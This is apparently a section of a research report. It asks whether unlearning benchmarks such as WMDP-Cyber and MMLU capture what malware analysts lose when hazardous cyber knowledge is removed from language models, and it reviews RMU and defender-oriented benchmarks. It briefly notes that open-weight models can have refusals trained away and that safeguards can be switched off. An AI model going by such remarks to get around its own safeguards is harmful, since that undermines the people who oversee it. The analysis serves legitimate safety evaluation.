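Across the four ordinary models, the officer's success rate is always ten points below the general score, so the two correlate perfectly. That pattern predicts a success rate of 79% with the altered version of D, but the actual rate is 63%. The correlation across all five models is still 0.83, which most researchers would call strong. A high correlation can therefore occur even when the prediction is far off for the one model that matters to the officer.

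The pattern fails after a removal because the removal is meant to change a few subjects without changing the general ability behind most scores. Similarly, larger cities have more restaurants and more hospitals, but counting the restaurants won't reveal that a hospital has closed. The general score reliably shows the loss only if the removal damages all subjects at once, which developers try to avoid.

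Zhou and colleagues tested changes within one model, though they added knowledge instead of removing it. They trained Llama-3-8B on different parts of LabSafety Bench. Training it to identify hazards improved its predictions of consequences more than training it to predict consequences did. They think this is because the hazard questions cover a wider range of material. Even though both tests concern laboratory safety, the effect of a change on one of them had to be measured, because the training material most similar to the test did not improve performance the most.

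Li and colleagues made the right kind of comparison for hazardous knowledge: they tested the same models on public and withheld questions before and after unlearning. To support premise 5, researchers would have to make the same comparison with professional tasks in place of the withheld questions. For instance, biosafety officers could review the same set of protocols using a model from before unlearning and the same model after it.

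## What test scores predict about malware analysis

Malware analysts work out what a malicious program does so that other people can remove it, block it and recognise it next time. The job depends more on skill than on recall. An analyst can look up what a single processor instruction does, but still has to keep track of thousands of them. A short exam question can show whether a model knows a fact, but much less about whether it could help someone through a long analysis. Premise 5 is therefore even weaker here than in medicine.

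### Where analysts need the attacker's knowledge

Suppose a company's security software flags a file that an employee has downloaded. An analyst starts with triage, which means deciding quickly whether the file is malicious and how urgent it is. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) cites an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day, so nobody can study them all closely. Analysts often run the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records which files the program opens and which servers it contacts. To interpret that record, they have to know how malware behaves differently from legitimate programs such as backup software, which also opens thousands of files.

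Malware often arrives inside a protective layer that hides its code. Removing this layer, called unpacking, takes some knowledge of how malware authors hide code. The code underneath is compiled, so a computer can run it but a person can't easily read it. The analyst uses a tool to turn it into assembly language, a list of elementary processor instructions, and works out what the instructions do together. Ordinary engineers also read assembly, such as when they look for a fault in a driver, but explaining why a malicious program contains a particular passage takes familiarity with what attackers want.

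Next, the analyst extracts indicators, which are traces such as a server address or a file name that other organisations can search for on their own machines. The analyst also writes detection rules, patterns that should match the malware and nothing else. A rule stays useful only if it relies on something the malware's author can't easily change, so the analyst has to predict what the author will change next. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026), which has models write rules for a sandbox, notes that writing a correct rule requires understanding the program's recorded instructions and the points where it tries to evade analysis.

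The last step in malware analysis is writing a report. *LCC-LLM* (2026), which presents a system for tracing malware to its source, says this work includes naming the malware's family, understanding its intent, matching its behaviour to known attack techniques and giving colleagues advice they can act on.

The table matches these steps to WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP. The matches are approximate because they rely on WMDP-Cyber's category names and descriptions.

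| Step | Attacker's knowledge it needs | Does WMDP-Cyber test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | How malicious programs behave | Partly, under background knowledge and attack tools |
| Unpacking | How authors hide code | Probably, under assembly code |
| Reading disassembled code | Little for reading it, more for explaining it | Yes, under assembly code and functions |
| Extracting indicators | How malware communicates | Partly, under network packets |
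| Writing detection rules | What an author can easily change | Hardly |
| Reporting | Names and aims of known techniques | Partly, under attack tools |

MMLU's 100 computer security questions are textbook questions. They may cover some of the vocabulary an analyst uses in triage and reports, but a model could answer them all without being able to reverse-engineer a program.

### What the cybersecurity questions ask for

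Of the 1,987 questions in the published WMDP-Cyber, 283 require the model to review assembly code, 300 to review functions and 298 to dissect network packets. These three tasks, which analysts do daily, make up 44% of the test, down from 49% in the earlier version.

Li and colleagues chose this emphasis because they consider finding a weakness and building an attack on it to be frequently the hardest part of a cyberattack, sometimes taking a skilled person years. Once somebody has packaged the result, much less skilled attackers can use it. Removing the abilities needed to find weaknesses and build attacks would therefore hinder attackers most. But finding a weakness in a program and working out what a malicious program does both begin with reading compiled code. *Reveree* (2026), a study of AI agents that read compiled code, describes this skill as the basis of both vulnerability discovery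 and malware analysis.

WMDP-Cyber's questions about code are also closer to real work than most exam questions, because the model has to interpret the code it is given. The benchmark arguably measures a useful part of an analyst's skill, and if so, a fall in the hazard score is evidence that analysts have lost something. An analyst with only the two usual scores would probably learn more about that loss from WMDP-Cyber than from MMLU.

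Li and colleagues' early unlearning method aimed at the analyst's job by name. It used a list of keywords that included "malware analysis" and "reverse engineering". For each keyword k, the researchers gave the original model two prompts and subtracted the resulting activations:

v(k) = h_old("You are a novice at k") − h_old("You are an expert at k")

Training then pushed the model's activations for forget-set text in the direction of a v(k) drawn at random from the list:

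L_forget = the average over forget-set text of ‖h_new − (h_old + c·v(k))‖²

When the topic drawn was "malware analysis", training aimed to make the model process hazardous text more as a novice malware analyst would. The text used to preserve the model's other abilities came from Wikipedia, which contains little that would protect an expert-level ability to read assembly.

RMU, the published method, uses a meaningless random direction instead, so these keywords no longer affect it. Its forget set still overlaps with analysts' work. Li and colleagues collected it from GitHub using search terms that include "dynamic analysis" (studying a program by running it) and "network sniffing" (recording traffic). But their filter for offensive detail should have removed most ordinary guides to running a sandbox.

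They write that most cybersecurity knowledge can serve both attack and defence, and they don't claim that analysts would be unaffected. They give the example of anomaly detection, where progress could warn a power grid's operator about unusual activity but could also teach an attacker to look normal. They consider both the biology and cybersecurity questions useful for measuring hazard, but think the biology questions may be the better guide to what a developer should remove.

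### How little the two scores can register

In the earlier version of the WMDP paper, Zephyr-7B scored 42.9% on WMDP-Cyber before unlearning. After correction for guessing, this means it could answer only about 24% of the questions. Its score could fall by only about 18 points before reaching the 25% expected from chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how unlearning would affect a model that reads code well.

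The computer security score has plenty of room to fall, but the test has only 100 questions. Zephyr-7B's 13-point fall was within the unpaired sampling error, while Yi-34B's 38-point fall exceeded it.

The published version gives results for RMU on three models, including Mixtral-8x7B, another open model.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | Computer security | Whole MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% → 28.2% | 65% → 45% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
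| Yi-34B | 49.7% → 29.0% | 84% → 46% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% → 30.8% | 80% → 58% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

All three computer security scores fell by more than the unpaired margins of 12 to 14 points. They also fell by more points than the hazard scores did, partly because they started higher. After correction for guessing, the models' scores fell by about four fifths on WMDP-Cyber and by between two fifths and two thirds on computer security. That is some sign that the removal was selective, but the loss would still matter to an analyst who relied on one of these models.

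Scores in college computer science held up much better. Zephyr-7B's fell by one point and Yi-34B's by six, while Mixtral's rose by three. This supports the optimistic argument that most of what an analyst needs may come from general programming ability, which a model learns from huge amounts of ordinary code and which removal leaves mostly intact. The argument is weaker the more malware analysis depends on skills separate from programming, and tests based on defenders' work give some evidence on how separate they are.

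### Tests based on defenders' work

Many cybersecurity benchmarks are quizzes. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which combines several existing tests, separates knowledge benchmarks from practical challenges because the knowledge benchmarks focus on theory and reasoning. They include SecEval, with more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and CyberMetric, with about 10,000.

CTIBench, also in that group, has a more varied set of tasks on threat intelligence, the study of who is attacking and how. According to *RedSage* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a security model, these include answering multiple-choice questions, tracing a software flaw to its underlying cause, predicting a flaw's severity and picking out attack techniques from an incident description. *CTIConnect* (2025) also lists a task on identifying the attacker, and notes that CTIBench tested models without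 letting them look things up, as analysts do. All these tasks start with text already written about a flaw or an attack. A model could therefore do well on CTIBench and be useful for writing the report, yet be no help with the malware itself. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a review of such tests, describes a successor called AthenaBench that draws on live databases and asks models to recommend countermeasures. Its scenarios are also written descriptions, mostly generated by GPT models and checked by humans.

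CyberSOCEval comes closer to malware analysis. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, ran real malware samples in a sandbox and gave models the resulting reports and 609 multiple-choice questions about them. Llama models drafted the questions, and cybersecurity experts checked and edited every one. A question can have up to ten options, any number of which may be right, and a model gets credit only if it chooses all the right ones and no wrong ones. Ten options allow 1,023 possible selections, so guessing scores only 0.63% on average across the test.

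Models from five developers, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got between 23% and 34% of the malware questions right. On a companion set of 588 questions about threat-intelligence reports, models that can read images scored between 43% and 53%. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do far better. Because the scoring is strict, the percentages also can't be compared with scores on a four-choice test. Still, the results show that multiple-choice tests can be hard. This one is hard because the model has to interpret a long technical record and gains little by eliminating a few implausible answers.

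Deason and colleagues were surprised that models trained to reason at length had a much smaller advantage than they do in mathematics and coding. They suspect these models need more training on security material, but they didn't test this by training a model on it. If they are right, general ability doesn't fully make up for a lack of specialised experience, and removing security material would hurt analysts' work more than the steady computer science scores suggest.

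The CyberSOCEval paper also does not make the inference in premise 5, even for a test this close to the job. It says that multiple choice is an imperfect proxy for work that requires free answers and decisions about when to act, and it warns against reading a score as a prediction of performance in a particular company. According to the paper, the test can show which of two systems reasons better about security. A developer comparing a model before and after removal needs that kind of comparison, so CyberSOCEval would be a much better retention check for analysts than MMLU.

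The test isn't practical for every model, though. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) uses the threat-intelligence questions but omits the malware ones, because their prompts can be up to 128,000 tokens long and its small models were trained on at most 8,000 at a time. Even the shortened prompts need about 32,000. A quiz question fits in almost any model's context window, so a model can get a respectable score on a quiz even if it couldn't read a whole sandbox report.

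Other tests are not multiple-choice. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent investigates attacks on a controlled Microsoft cloud environment by searching 57 tables of security logs. In each of the 7,542 questions, the agent starts from one end of a chain of evidence and must find something at the other end. This is more like investigating a company's network than studying a single program.

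*SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) directly tests one step of malware analysis, extracting web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file traces from malicious scripts. The best model reached an F1 score of 65.4 out of 100, and models missed far more of the indicators that depend on how the program works. Different models made different kinds of mistakes, so the paper recommends checking each model's output for its usual errors. In an experiment, giving a small open model simple text-processing tools and training it on the task made its answers more precise. The help an analyst gets therefore depends on the model's tools as well as its knowledge, as it did for clinicians with a literature search.

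### Choosing answers compared with hands-on work

The clearest comparison of multiple-choice and practical tests on one model comes from research on attacking computer systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) summarises a study of capture-the-flag competitions, in which players examine or break into practice systems to find hidden text. The study turned material from more than 700 competitions into 1,996 multiple-choice questions and as many open ones. GPT-4o answered 87.83% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and did substantially worse on the open ones. It solved only 19.5% of actual challenges when it couldn't look anything up.

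The two percentages measure different things, so the 68-point gap isn't an error in the multiple-choice test. Simple arithmetic can explain how such a gap arises. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and every step has to succeed, then

chance of finishing the job = pⁿ

At 88% per step, a 13-step job succeeds only about 19% of the time. A modest loss of knowledge can compound in the same way. Suppose removal lowers a model's success at each of the analyst's six steps from 95% to 85%. Success at the whole job then falls from 74% to 38%, a loss of 36 points compared with 10 per step. Real analysts notice and correct some mistakes, which makes the loss smaller, but even a perfect test of each separate step would understate what an analyst loses on the complete job.

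*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) addresses this question for defenders. It follows a real threat-intelligence workflow through triage, deeper searching and report drafting, with reference answers by security researchers. According to the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), *CyberThreat-Eval* tested whether results on structured benchmarks carry over to open-ended analysis and found that they don't. The survey describes the benchmark as the most realistic evaluation it reviewed, although the workflow came from a single organisation, which hasn't fully published the experts' criteria.

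The best hands-on evidence about malware comes from SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark built by Spence and colleagues. A model may recognise a well-known program and skip most of the analysis, so experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs, averaging nearly 17,000 lines each. Four of them imitate malware without doing real harm. In these four, the agent has a defender's task: it must undo the program's effects on an infected system while preserving the user's data. Compiling the programs in different ways, with and without protective layers, produced 262 versions with six automatically graded tasks each.

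Under the standard public conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the graded versions across all types of program, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. Both are strong at security work when they can see the source code, but Spence and colleagues conclude that this strength doesn't necessarily carry over to compiled programs. This is some evidence that a model's computer science score could hold steady while analysts lose help they need, though it isn't decisive, because these tasks may simply be harder than the source-code ones.

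The agents' mistakes were also unlike those of human analysts. Compiler optimisation rearranges a program's instructions and traditionally makes an analyst's work harder, but it barely affected the agents. Removing the names programmers had given to parts of the program made the agents perform much worse. Spence and colleagues think that current agents rely more on such names than on tracing the program's instructions. An agent that works this way needs to know what the names usually mean, and a filter could remove some of that knowledge even if it left the model's general programming ability intact. *REBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models recover missing names and data types from 96 compiled projects, also reports that the tasks were difficult for models.

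GPT-6 Astra did far better in its developer's own setup, which had no spending limit and switched off the safeguards against misuse. At least one of its four attempts succeeded for 99.2% of the versions. Single attempts could have been much less reliable, since four independent attempts with a 70% chance of success each would produce at least one success 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.3⁴). Spence and colleagues say that picking out the correct attempt is still difficult, and an analyst who does this needs much of the knowledge that the agent used.

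The result does change how much users could lose, because they can generally lose only the help the unaltered model was giving them. GPT-4o's low success rate on challenges suggests that an analyst in 2024 had fairly little to lose. A model as capable as Astra could save days of work, so an analyst could lose a great deal if it could no longer read compiled programs. Zephyr-7B's 13-point fall doesn't indicate how much.

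### How developers limit cyber capability in 2026

Astra scored almost perfectly once OpenAI had disabled its safeguards, so the safeguards restrict what the public can do with the model without removing the underlying knowledge. Spence and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested five such unrestricted settings and eight public ones.

By contrast, the training-data filters that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in most detail target biological and other unconventional weapons. Developers may also remove cybersecurity knowledge without announcing it, but the published attempts that report both scores are research experiments on open models such as Zephyr-7B and Llama.

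For most analysts who use a leading commercial model, the immediate problem is likely to be refused or blocked requests. A request to unpack a suspicious file can look the same whether it comes from an analyst or from a criminal who wants to improve the malware. A developer can at least lift the block for verified security professionals. The usual scores, from WMDP and MMLU, may not reflect this problem. If a separate classifier blocks requests before they reach the model, an evaluator who runs both benchmarks directly on the model will get the same results with or without the classifier.

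Removal is more likely to matter for open-weight models. A developer can't check who downloads one, and anyone can run it without an external classifier or train away its refusals. These models are also useful to analysts who can't send a client's confidential files to an outside company. If a developer removed cybersecurity knowledge from one, those analysts would have no unrestricted version to request and would have to find another model or do more of the work themselves.
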